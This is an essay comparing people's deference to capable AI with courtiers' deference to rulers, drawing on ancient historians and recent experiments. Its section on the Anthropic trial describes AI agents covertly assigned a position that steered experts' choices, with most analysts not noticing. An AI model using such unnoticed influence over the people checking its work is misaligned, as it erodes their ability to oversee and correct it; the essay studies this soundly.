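# Deference to Highly Capable AI Compared with Courtiers' Deference to Rulers

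## What does it mean to defer to a ruler, or to an AI system?

To defer is to follow another's judgment instead of one's own, whether or not one is persuaded. Courtiers deferred to kings, sometimes even when they believed the king was about to make a terrible mistake. People who work with artificial intelligence (AI) now often defer to its output, and psychologists and philosophers have begun to study why they do so even when they have reason to think the output is wrong. The two habits look alike, but it is less clear whether they have the same causes. If they don't, a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

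In the 480s BC Xerxes, king of Persia, called the leading Persians together to hear his plan for invading Greece. He said he did not want to seem to follow his own counsel alone, and he invited anyone who wished to speak. His cousin Mardonius praised the plan. The rest, according to Herodotus in the *Histories* (1920 translation), kept quiet, "not daring to utter any opinion contrary to what had been put forward". Only Artabanus, the king's uncle, objected, relying on his position. In the Standard Ebooks text of *Polymnia*, the seventh book of the work, Xerxes flies into a rage, tells Artabanus that kinship alone saves him from punishment, and orders him to stay behind with the women when the army marches. Overnight the king thinks better of it and announces that there will be no war. The Persians rejoice and bow down before him. (The change of heart did not last, and the invasion went ahead.)

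*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of deference to an AI system. A loan officer reads an application from a small-business owner with irregular but legitimate income. The officer thinks the applicant is probably creditworthy, but rates their confidence in that judgment at only two out of four. An AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the data behind the score include too few gig workers, which is a good reason to doubt the score for this applicant. The officer follows it anyway, giving the system's general accuracy as the reason.

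### Obeying, believing and being persuaded

The silent Persians were practising obedience, which means doing or saying what a power-holder wants, whatever one believes. Herodotus gives their fear as the reason for their silence, and their joy when Xerxes dropped the plan suggests that they had disliked it all along. (A sceptic could answer that people too frightened to disagree with a king would also have cheered whatever he announced next. That is one of the troubles with obedience: it makes people's behaviour nearly useless as evidence of what they think.)

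The loan officer faced no threat and was showing epistemic deference, which means believing what a source says because one thinks it more likely to be right than oneself. Pablo (2023), in an entry for the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people can defer in this way even when they ignore the source's reasons or find them unconvincing. This separates epistemic deference from persuasion. If the scoring system had pointed to an unpaid debt and the officer had confirmed it, the officer would reject the application because of the debt and could defend the decision without relying on the system.

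The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), revised in 2025, distinguishes a theoretical authority, whose judgment is a reason to believe something, from a practical authority, whose directives are reasons to act. A doctor giving a diagnosis is a theoretical authority, and a state setting a speed limit is a practical one. The entry also quotes Robert Paul Wolff's stricter account of obedience, in which a person obeys only if they do what someone says because that person says it. By Wolff's standard, a courtier who complies purely to avoid execution is not quite obeying. The everyday sense of "obey" includes this kind of compliance, so it is the more useful sense for describing courts.

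Obedience and belief can produce the same spoken answer, so an experimenter who wants to tell them apart has to compare what people say in front of others with what they write on their own. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, with 165 people in Russia, including a control group. Participants answered moral dilemmas aloud and then on an individual form. Some did this on a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer, and on most of the dilemmas ordinary moral opinion would reject that answer. Others heard the answers from what they believed was an AI system, but a team member was playing recordings of a synthetic voice. In one version the voice gave only an answer, and in another it added a sentence or two of ethical justification.

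When people faced a human majority, 56% of their spoken answers differed from the ones they wrote on the form. The figure was 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% with the AI that gave none. The 0.8% means little, because answers without reasons moved people much less, and those who ignored them had no reason to write something different from what they said. The 2.6% is more informative, because the AI that gave reasons shifted spoken answers about as far as the human majority did, yet people almost always wrote down what they had said.

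The experiment cannot show whether participants were persuaded or were deferring, and the participants may not have been able to tell either. One said that the AI had made the right position clearer and that the decision was entirely their own, but also said, when asked, that the AI knew more about morality than they did. The groups were small (about 40 people each) and the AI was a recording, so the exact percentages may not hold in other settings. But the difference between 56% and 2.6% is too large to attribute to chance.

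### A ruler can punish

The chief difference between deferring to a ruler and deferring to an AI system is that only the ruler can punish people who disagree. One participant explained why the machine's opinion carried no weight: "What is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." The reason to listen to an AI system is how often it has been right. Psychologists would say that it exerts informational pressure, which comes from believing that others are probably correct, but little normative pressure, which comes from fearing the social consequences of disagreeing. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems at once, reviews earlier work in which normative pressure was generally weaker from machines than from people, though it grew when designers made robots look or behave more like people.

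One complication is that an AI system usually sits inside an institution, which can punish people for not deferring to it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, summarising a Wall Street Journal story of June 2023, describes Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert indicated that her patient had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. She was sure the algorithm had failed to account for the patient's leukaemia. By her account, overriding it required a doctor's approval and exposed her to discipline if she was wrong, so she drew the patient's blood, despite some risk of causing an infection. The test came back negative. The hospital disputes part of her account, saying that it recommends such protocols but doesn't require them, and that nurses face discipline only for something blatantly against standards of care.

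Whoever is right about the rules, Beebe obeyed her employer without believing the machine. Her case does not seem to be rare. National Nurses United, a union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said that AI had prompted them towards choices they thought were against their patients' interests. Of those, 17% said they were free to override it, 31% said they were not, and 34% needed someone's permission. The union campaigns on the issue and is not a neutral pollster, but Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers that shows a similar pattern. Many of them did not think risk-assessment software very reliable but preferred to use it anyway because it lowered their own professional risk. These cases belong with the Persians, and anyone who treats them as misplaced trust in machines will propose the wrong remedy.

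The other complication is that people often do not know an AI system's record. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) compares a chatbot with a washing machine that predicts when its cycle will end. The washing machine's owner soon learns how far to trust the prediction, because they can see when the cycle ends. A chatbot's user could check its answers too, but seldom does. The paper cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people shown one of Google's AI summaries click through to the source to verify it. It argues that people defer when they perceive that the system knows better, and that fluent, reasoned-sounding text can create this perception without any record behind it. The record is what would justify deference to an AI system, but the actual cause may be something closer to an impressive manner, which resembles deference at a court.

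### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and the checker

Researchers who study aviation and medicine call misplaced deference to a machine "automation bias". It means accepting a machine's output despite available evidence against it, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes both errors in its account of the term. A pilot makes the first error by shutting down the engine named in a faulty checklist when the instruments indicate the other one, and the second by letting the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alarm has sounded.

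The definition depends on what evidence was available. A person who follows a wrong answer with no means of knowing better is unlucky, and Jovchevski and colleagues would also excuse someone whose workload left no time to look. They divide the remaining cases into weak automation bias, where people never consult the contrary evidence, and strong automation bias, where people have seen it and follow the machine anyway. The weak kind is a sort of negligence, and only the strong kind involves epistemic deference. The loan officer is an example of the strong kind.

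Going along with a machine is not always a mistake, though. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues that the same paper discusses, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they gave up their own view for the AI's. Twenty-nine of those switches improved the estimate. The other 38, about 7% of assisted estimates, replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one, and only these count as automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), also on pathology, recommends the same measure because it separates the bias from other errors of thinking.

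The measure is clean, but it classifies people by outcome. An expert who switched and was wrong may have reasoned as well as one who switched and was right. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that users trust a system too much whenever their trust exceeds its abilities, no matter how unsure of themselves they feel. That seems right for the loan officer, who knew of a specific flaw in the data, but it is harder to accept for a pathologist who knew of none.

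The opposite failing is algorithm aversion: rejecting a machine's advice even where it is better than one's own judgment. It typically sets in after people have watched the machine make a mistake. A courtier has no real counterpart to it, since he could hardly ignore the king once the king had been wrong a few times. Users of AI can and do, which is a reason to be careful with any general statement that people trust these systems too much. Several of Venerina's participants waved the bare-answer AI away as a soulless or half-trained machine. (That was not aversion in the strict sense, as nothing suggested that its answers were better than theirs.)

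A checker is a person placed to test a decision and object to it, such as a counsellor, a reviewer or an auditor. The Persians whom Xerxes invited to speak held this role briefly, and the loan officer holds it as a job. A checker has to be able to see an error and be free to point it out, and it is possible to have one without the other. Beebe saw the error but did not feel free to point it out. *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay Stein wrote with the help of AI tools, describes the reverse. An office worker asks an AI assistant whether a contract clause is enforceable, gets a confident answer with citations, and sends an email relying on it. The worker was free to call a lawyer but had no way of telling a good answer from a bad one.

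### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI systems now outperform specialists on many tasks. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some of them already qualify as epistemic authorities, meaning sources substantially better placed than their user to find the truth in some field. The list of fields keeps growing. A 2024 survey cited by Lange still counted competition mathematics among AI's weak points, but that is no longer true. Lack and colleagues are more doubtful about medicine, and point to a systematic review in which very few of the studies claiming that AI beat clinicians were designed well enough to support the claim. Their criticism applies mostly to older diagnostic software. It is a fair warning about how AI's track record gets established, but it gives little reason to think the systems of late 2026 are inferior to clinicians.

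Yet people are still supposed to approve or correct the work. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes the expectation that clinicians should keep the authority to decide and take the blame when things go wrong, and notes that the European Union's AI Act requires continuing human oversight of diagnostic AI. Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, overrule or stop it. But the overseer is increasingly less reliable than the system. Reviewers will therefore often be wrong when they overrule it, but if they never do, their review adds only formal approval.

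### Three claims to test

Anyone who likens AI's users to courtiers is making at least three claims, and any of them could fail while the others stood.

One claim is that people stop contradicting a ruler or system whose power impresses them. A king's power is his command over people's lives and careers, and an AI system's is its capability. Evidence for the claim has to come from cases where the system is wrong and the person checking it has some way of knowing that. A drop in objections alone would not prove it, because people should object less to a system that makes fewer mistakes.

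Another is that the people able to contradict the ruler or the AI system disappear. A king can banish his critics or decline to appoint any, whereas a person who defers to AI may stay in post but lose the ability to contradict it. Stein gives the example of a hiring manager who lets an AI system summarise and rank the applicants, reads fewer applications over time, and grows less sure what a strong candidate looks like. This is usually called deskilling, the loss of an ability because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice.

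The last is that institutions can protect dissent, for example by appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against a proposal whatever they personally believe. Artabanus gave Xerxes a reason to want one when he said that without an opposing opinion there is nothing to choose between, just as one judges gold by rubbing it against other gold. But Artabanus could dissent safely because he was the king's uncle. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how a Nevada nurse, Adam Hart, refused to give intravenous fluids prompted by a sepsis alert, because the patient's kidneys were failing and the fluid might have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give them anyway, but a doctor happened to overhear the argument and ordered a different treatment.

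Both men got away with it through a kind of luck, and a rule might protect people more reliably. It would help people like Beebe, who know what they want to say but fear the consequences. It is much less clear how a rule could help the loan officer, because the officer was never afraid.

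## Why did people at court not contradict the ruler?

The most obvious reason was fear, which Roman senators had good cause to feel under Tiberius, who became emperor in AD 14. In *The Annals*, Tacitus writes that Tiberius could twist a word or a look into a crime and store it up for later. The old treason law had punished deeds, such as betraying an army. His predecessor, Augustus, extended it to libellous writings, and under Tiberius a remark was enough for a charge. The accuser of Granius Marcellus, a provincial governor, picked out the worst features of the emperor's character and alleged that Marcellus had talked about them. Accurate criticisms made a critic easier to convict because, as Tacitus puts it, "The things were true, and so were believed to have been said."

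People who had said nothing were also afraid. In AD 22 another governor, Gaius Silanus, stood trial for extortion. According to Tacitus (2017 translation), his accusers added a charge of treason so that no relative would dare to speak up for him.

The senators flattered Tiberius more than he wanted. One proposed putting up a day's decrees in gold letters in the Senate House, and Tiberius condemned the idea as un-Roman. He used to leave the chamber saying in Greek, "Oh, men made for slavery!" Donne, in *Tacitus*, quotes an assessment that for at least eight years Tiberius let leading senators debate freely and checked flattery of himself. It is hard to believe that fear produced all of the flattery, though one could argue that it did, since Tiberius was so hard to read that people overdid the praise to be safe. Even that wasn't always safe. When Junius Gallio proposed privileged theatre seats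 for retired guardsmen, Tacitus reports, the emperor threw him out of the Senate and then out of Italy.

Tacitus was a senator who wrote about a century after the events. He knew his evidence was poor. He says that historians falsified their accounts out of terror while the emperors lived, and wrote with hatred after the emperors died. His accounts of what people said in the Senate are probably more reliable than his confident reports of Tiberius's secret thoughts.

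### Favour and office

In about 1552 Étienne de la Boétie, a French law student, wondered how one man could frighten a whole country. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* (2013 edition), he allowed that two people, or possibly ten, might be afraid of one, but he did not think cowardice could explain why a million obeyed. A tyrant has two eyes and two hands like anyone else, so la Boétie reasoned that the tyrant's subjects must be watching and acting for him. He told them, "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," because he thought the tyrant would fall if they stopped.

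Étienne de La Boétie thought people keep obeying a tyrant largely because of a chain of dependants. Five or six people have the ruler's ear and share in his profits. Under them, six hundred more profit, who in turn give six thousand others posts in provincial government and finance. In the end, almost as many people see an advantage in tyranny as would want freedom. Tacitus describes something similar at Rome, where the boldest nobles had died in the civil wars and the rest gained more wealth and higher office the more willing they were to be slaves.

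La Boétie also noticed that a peasant under a tyrant is in one way freer than a courtier. The peasant only has to follow orders, but the courtier also has to guess what the ruler wants from his tone of voice and glance, and make the ruler's preferences his own. This harms the quality of advice more than plain obedience does, because a courtier who anticipates an order changes his opinion to suit the ruler before anyone hears it, while someone who waits for the order can at least object to it.

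A ruler who asks for plain speaking may only get subtler flattery. Plutarch, a Greek essayist and biographer writing around AD 100, warned in *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* (How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend) that the dangerous flatterer is sober, busy and serious, and never seems to flatter. He tells of a senator who announced that he would name a fault that everyone blamed Tiberius for but nobody had dared to mention. The fault was that Tiberius worked too hard. An orator who was listening remarked that such frankness would ruin the man.

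### Awe and habit

*Flattery, Truth-telling, and Social Theory*, a recent article on the ancient idea of the flatterer, separates his slavishness from his calculation and notes that he can have one without the other. The calculating flatterer wants the ruler's favour. Adam Smith explained the slavish kind in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), where he argued that people defer to the great mostly out of admiration for their situation, and less often in the hope of getting something from them. He thought we find it hard to oppose a king to his face, even if reason tells us that kings are the servants of the people. Smith believed that this disposition helped to keep society in order, and he also came to think that it was the main cause of the corruption of people's moral judgment.

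La Boétie was less forgiving and compared dazzled courtiers to moths. He thought people were more in awe of a ruler when they knew little about him. The Assyrian kings, he says, rarely appeared in public, so their subjects could wonder whether they were more than human, and submitted more readily because they did not know what sort of master they had.

A more respectable kind of awe comes from success. La Boétie imagines a people who come to obey and depend on a man of rare foresight and courage because he has protected them well. He calls their gratitude reasonable but their dependence imprudent, because it moves the man from a position where he was doing good to one where he can do harm. This kind of awe is close to a judgment based on evidence, but a ruler's courtiers can make that evidence unreliable. Plutarch mentions a runner, Crison of Himera, who let Alexander the Great beat him in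 a race. Alexander noticed and was indignant, but a less observant king would have believed that he was fast.

People who can't remember any other arrangement defer out of habit. La Boétie says that the first generation submits because it has to, and that the next obeys without regret, like horses that fight the bit at first and later enjoy showing off their harness. When Tiberius came to power in AD 14, Rome had been under one man's control for more than forty years. Tacitus writes, "How few were left who had seen the republic!" A young senator could find it natural that the emperor decided things, even if he was neither afraid nor greedy.

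### Not knowing what the others think

La Boétie's advice to "resolve to serve no more" works only if many people follow it together. A courtier who stopped serving alone would be replaced, so each needed to know that the others were ready to stop too. This was hard to learn at court, where people hid their feelings. Tacitus says that when Augustus died, the senators controlled their expressions to show neither joy at his death nor sorrow at his successor's accession, and those of the highest rank took the most care.

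The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a view one does not hold. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that it hides people's opinions from one another as well as from the ruler. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must speak up before that person will join in. Imagine ten officers who all privately oppose a plan. The first will object even if he is alone, the second will object only after two others have, and the remaining eight have thresholds running from two to nine. The first officer objects, nobody joins him, and the ruler dismisses him as a crank and takes the other nine for supporters. If the second officer needed only one other person to object first, he would join the first, the two of them would bring in the third, and so on until all ten were objecting, even though nobody had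 changed his mind about the plan.

Whether people at court felt able to disagree with the ruler depended partly on who spoke first. At the trial of Granius Marcellus, Tiberius lost his temper and swore that he would vote openly. A senator named Piso asked when he would vote, explaining that if Tiberius went first, he would know what to follow, but if Tiberius went last, he was afraid of disagreeing with him by accident. Tacitus counts this question among the last signs of a dying freedom. Tiberius regretted his outburst and let the Senate acquit Marcellus of treason.

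### Alexander, who kept winning

The court of Alexander the Great, king of Macedon, shows these motives together, because he could punish and reward as he liked and had also earned much of his reputation. In 327 BC the defenders of a cliff fortress in Sogdiana, in Central Asia, told him to go and find soldiers with wings. Three hundred of his men climbed the cliff by night with ropes and iron tent pegs. Thirty fell to their deaths, and the defenders surrendered when they saw the rest at the top. Arrian writes in *Anabasis of Alexander* that by the next such fortress, success had made Alexander so bold that he thought every place ought to be open to him. He took that one as well, so a counsellor who kept telling him that things couldn't be done would often have been wrong.

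People were also afraid of Alexander. In 330 BC he had executed an officer, Philotas, over a suspected plot, and then sent men to kill Philotas's father, the old general Parmenio. According to Plutarch's *Life of Alexander*, this made many of Alexander's friends fear him.

Alexander killed Cleitus, an officer who had once saved his life in battle, after Cleitus contradicted him at a drinking party in 328 BC. In Arrian's version, flatterers were comparing Alexander with Heracles, and Cleitus replied that Alexander's deeds were not so marvellous and were mostly the work of the Macedonians. In Plutarch's, the quarrel began with a song that mocked some defeated Macedonian generals. In the Roman historian Curtius's version, according to the notes to *The Anabasis of Alexander*, Alexander himself belittled his father Philip, and Cleitus dared to defend the dead Parmenio. Aristobulus, who knew Alexander,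 gave no cause for the quarrel and blamed only Cleitus, for coming back after a friend had led him out. Chrysanthou, in *Reading History Ethically*, argues that Plutarch shaped the scene to make readers think about Alexander's character, which is a reason not to treat the dialogue as a transcript. But Arrian and Plutarch agree that Cleitus was drunk and would not stop, and that Alexander ran him through with a spear and was horrified at what he had done.

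When Alexander shouted for his guards, nobody came, and he complained that he was now a king in name only. Plutarch adds that Alexander punched a trumpeter for hesitating to sound the alarm, and that the trumpeter was later credited with keeping the camp calm. This fits la Boétie's argument that a ruler's power depends on the consent of those who obey him. But Alexander was still able to kill Cleitus himself, so the argument would have given courtiers little comfort.

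Alexander saw at once that he had done wrong, and his court tried to talk him out of it. He lay weeping and called himself the murderer of his friends, until the philosopher Anaxarchus told him that whatever a king does is just. Curtius, according to *The Anabasis of Alexander*, even has the army vote that Cleitus had deserved to die. Arrian thought that Anaxarchus had done the king more harm than the grief had. But he also thought that Cleitus should have kept quiet, as long as he didn't join in the flattery. (Arrian governed a province for a Roman emperor, and may have found this natural advice.)

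The next year Alexander wanted his Greek and Macedonian followers to prostrate themselves before him, as Persians did before their kings, though Greeks kept that gesture for the gods. In Arrian's main account, Alexander had arranged for Anaxarchus to propose it at a party. Most of the Macedonians disliked it and said nothing. Callisthenes, a historian related to Aristotle, argued against it at length. When Alexander saw that the Macedonians were pleased, he told them to forget about prostration. In another story, which Plutarch takes from a writer called Chares, each guest bowed to the king and received a kiss. Callisthenes skipped the bow, and when Alexander refused him the kiss, he said loudly that he would leave the poorer by one kiss.

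Habit is easy to see in this scene. After the speech, the senior Persians got up and prostrated themselves one after another, and a Macedonian officer laughed at one of them for doing it badly. Both groups faced the same king, who could have punished any of them. The comparison is imperfect because the Persians were a conquered people and may have had more to fear.

Callisthenes got his way but later lost his life. According to Plutarch, he had already had a kind of warning. Alexander once invited him to show off his eloquence by listing the Macedonians' faults, for their own improvement, and then declared that the speech proved Callisthenes' ill will. When some of the royal pages plotted to murder Alexander, Callisthenes' enemies accused him of encouraging them. Ptolemy and Aristobulus, who had been close to Alexander, wrote that the pages had named him. Arrian says most writers disagreed,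 and Plutarch cites a letter in which Alexander reported that the pages had said under torture that they acted alone.

The sources disagree about how Callisthenes died. Ptolemy wrote that Alexander had him tortured and hanged, Aristobulus that he died a natural death in chains, and Chares that he spent seven months in fetters awaiting trial and died of obesity and lice. Arrian remarks that even two trustworthy men who were close to the king at the time gave conflicting accounts of something so well known. In all three accounts Callisthenes died a prisoner, so any of them would have taught courtiers that it was dangerous to contradict the king.

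### Coenus at the Hyphasis

In 326 BC, at the river Hyphasis in India, Alexander wanted to keep marching east and his soldiers did not. They were already holding meetings around the camp, where some complained and others swore to go no further. Alexander called his officers together, made a speech and asked anyone who disagreed to say so. A long silence followed, and he had to ask several times. Arrian explains that the officers did not dare to oppose him and did not want to agree.

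At last Coenus, a senior commander, spoke on behalf of the ordinary soldiers. He said that few of the men who had set out were still there, and that they longed to see their parents, wives and children. He suggested that Alexander could go home and come back with younger troops. The officers applauded, and many wept.

Coenus told Alexander that with such an army he had nothing to fear from any enemy, but he disputed whether the men could and would go on. Alexander's victories proved very little about that, and the soldiers knew more about their own exhaustion than the king did.

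Alexander was annoyed. The next day he announced that he would go on with volunteers, then shut himself in his tent to see whether the men would change their minds. They kept silent, and this time their silence meant refusal. According to Arrian, who cites Ptolemy here, Alexander sacrificed for the crossing, the omens were bad, and he announced that the army would turn back. The omens may have been welcome, since they let him give way to the gods as well as to his soldiers. Coenus fell ill and died not long afterwards, and the king gave him as grand a funeral as circumstances allowed. Arrian gives no hint of foul play, though the timing looks suspicious.

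Ancient historians often composed the speeches in their books, and Arrian wrote more than four centuries after the event, so the arguments may be his own. The evidence for the army's refusal and the retreat is stronger.

Coenus and Callisthenes both said aloud what others privately thought, and Kuran's thresholds help explain why they fared differently. Callisthenes was a foreigner with no troops and few friends, and nobody joined him. Everyone in the room joined Coenus, who also had the backing of an army whose soldiers had already learned one another's opinions in those meetings around the camp. Alexander could punish a historian, but he could not punish the soldiers because he needed them to march.

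### Which of these need a ruler who can punish?

Fear of punishment requires someone who can punish. Self-interest almost does too, because someone has to control the offices and the money, and taking them away is a punishment. But whoever can punish need not be the person or system whose judgment people defer to. The nurse who feared discipline for overriding a sepsis alert, for example, was afraid of her hospital, not the alert system.

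A ruler's reputation alone can inspire awe. The admirers Smith describes mostly expected nothing from the great, and the Assyrians in la Boétie submitted to kings they had never seen. Plutarch says that flatterers crowd around power and slip away as soon as it fades, so a ruler's loss of power can help distinguish awe from self-interest. People who still can't bring themselves to contradict him were presumably in awe of him.

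La Boétie usually describes the habit of obedience as beginning with force, but in his example of the trusted protector it begins with good service, so a ruler could also create it just by being useful. People can also be ignorant of each other's opinions without a tyrant, as long as they have some reason to keep their doubts to themselves, such as not wanting to look foolish in front of colleagues.

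Fear and self-interest make people defer to a machine only because of the institution around it, whereas awe, habit and ignorance of what colleagues think could make them defer to the machine itself. This makes Coenus's speech to Alexander a less encouraging example than it first appears. It worked because the officers already disagreed with Alexander and were waiting for someone to say so. If they had believed that Alexander knew best, they would have had no reason to applaud.

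## How often do people follow AI when it is wrong?

Alexander's officers at the Hyphasis had already formed their opinions when he asked for them, but people who work with AI often form theirs while the AI is making suggestions. This makes it hard to tell afterwards which opinions are their own. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a trial that avoided this problem by choosing the AI's opinions at random.

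They ran it for Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, with 50 specialists in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what). Each specialist used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, to find out whether an advisory programme had made a fictional cooperative's farms more productive. They then had to recommend what the cooperative should do with the programme.

Each analyst made four choices of method, each with two reasonable options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. A coin flip decided which option the analyst's agent would favour, and nobody told the analysts this. The agents had to argue for their option without distorting the data, and to give it up if the evidence went against it, according to a Romanian news report, Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata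 experților*.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip determined that option, so analysts who ignored the agent would still have chosen it about 50% of the time. Allowing for this chance agreement, about 72% of the choices would have been different if the coins had landed the other way.

Having an opinion beforehand only partly protected analysts from the agent's influence. Mediafax reports that among analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed.

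Nobody in this trial followed a wrong answer, because neither option was wrong. The trial measures influence, and an Italian technology site makes a fair point about it in TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*: following a sound argument does not amount to giving up one's judgment. Still, an analyst who had weighed both options would not have depended so heavily on which of them the agent happened to argue for. (Then again, if two options really are about equally good, a small push is enough to settle the matter.)

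The agents had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, and when it didn't, 36% did. In the main analysis the effect was about 17 percentage points and could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). By that stage the analysts had an estimate of the programme's effect and a threshold to compare it with, which left them less to decide. But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. Herdagdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme from the coin flips alone, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86% figure.

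When the analysts later explained their choices, 77% repeated points the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. A Ukrainian news report, Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, adds that the agent swayed these analysts about as much as it swayed those who gave it more credit. A courtier who praised a plan he disliked knew he was doing so, but the analysts' own accounts don't reliably show whether they were persuaded or deferring.

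Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption about such work, which is that the agent writes the code and the expert makes the decisions that matter. The trial is bad news for that assumption, but it covered a single task, and the researchers had deliberately made the agents' preferences stronger than they would normally be. Nor is there any sign that the agents made the work worse. Three of the 50 analysts made serious errors of method, compared with six of 11 others who chose to work without AI. (Those 11 were less experienced on average, so the comparison does not show that the agents helped, either.)

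### Wrong answers that people could have checked

To measure error, researchers need questions that have right answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

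Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Some worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give correct answers to some questions and wrong answers to others. People with access consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they scored 25 percentage points higher than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even when they had copied a mistake.

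The 15-point fall in scores understates how many people followed the wrong answers. Copying a wrong answer from a chatbot doesn't lower the score of someone who would have failed the puzzle anyway, so the fall reflects only people who showed automation bias by following the chatbot when they would otherwise have got the puzzle right.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with using a calculator, where a person deliberately hands over one defined task and keeps control of the rest. People surrendered more often if they trusted AI more, scored lower on reasoning tests, or enjoyed hard thinking less. The term sounds more sweeping than the results, because many participants answered a given question without consulting the chatbot, and some overruled it.

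### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people who are unsure still decline to answer a question when an AI system offers them an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave a question blank or say that they didn't know.

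In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask an AI system. When the experiment was repeated, the figures were 44% and 3%. It made little difference whether people had to request the AI's answer or simply saw it on the screen.

The AI's answers were nearly always wrong. When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%, about two-thirds fewer. Some people must have given up a right answer they knew, or would have worked out, for the AI's wrong one, because guessing wrong instead of leaving a blank would not reduce the number of right answers. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average rating rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

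Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the advice was too bad for the result to be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. That goes a little too far, because the participants did not know they were asking the AI about its weakest subject. A person who thinks a source is probably right has a good reason to stop saying "I don't know". The loss of right answers is more troubling than the disappearance of "I don't know" answers, since the people who lost right answers had some evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's.

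### How often is the AI wrong in the first place?

These results provide very little evidence about how often AI makes mistakes. Marcoccia and colleagues chose film details because their model, Step 3.5 Flash, reliably got them wrong. When they tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often answered the others correctly. Shaw and Nave planted their chatbot's errors. Both teams needed many errors to study how people respond to them.

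The damage in everyday use depends on how often the AI is wrong multiplied by how often people follow it when it is wrong. Suppose people accept 80% of an AI system's errors. If the system gets 30 questions in every 100 wrong, they will accept 24 wrong answers. If it gets two wrong, they will accept one or two, even though they are no more careful.

Shaw and Nave's figures suggest that people could benefit from using the chatbot even if it were often wrong. If it were right half the time, its users would gain 25 points on half of the questions and lose 15 on the other half, leaving them 5 points better off overall than people working alone. They would break even if it were right on only 37.5% of questions. This assumes that people would follow a good chatbot and a bad one equally readily, which is probably false, but it shows how a person can trust a chatbot too much every time it is wrong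 and still do better overall by using it.

Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers become as rare when the AI is usually right. It would be surprising if a more accurate AI made people more willing to admit ignorance.

### Would people have followed a human adviser?

People also take bad advice from one another, so some of this deference may have little to do with AI. Marcoccia and colleagues cite older research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards someone else's advice, even when moving halfway would have made them more accurate. Their own participants were remarkably compliant by comparison. But the earlier studies used different tasks, and a fair comparison would give people the same advice from a person and from a machine.

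Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos made that comparison in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (June 2026), an experiment with 1,339 practising teachers in Greece. A training site describes the experiment in *The harsh verdict gets a pass*. The teachers saw a piece of student work with a recommended grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. It was too harsh for some of the work, which deserved an 8, and too generous for the rest, which deserved a 2. Half the teachers believed a colleague had recommended the grade, and half believed an algorithm had.

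If a recommendation was too harsh, teachers gave grades that were 22% further from the correct grade when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a colleague. If the recommendation was too generous, its supposed source made no measurable difference.

This effect is much smaller than the headline figures from the other experiments because it includes only the extra influence a wrong recommendation has when it is attributed to an "algorithm". Teachers also missed the correct grade when they thought the advice came from a human. In investment experiments, AI and human advice influenced people about equally, which also suggests that much of the deference to AI is ordinary deference to advice.

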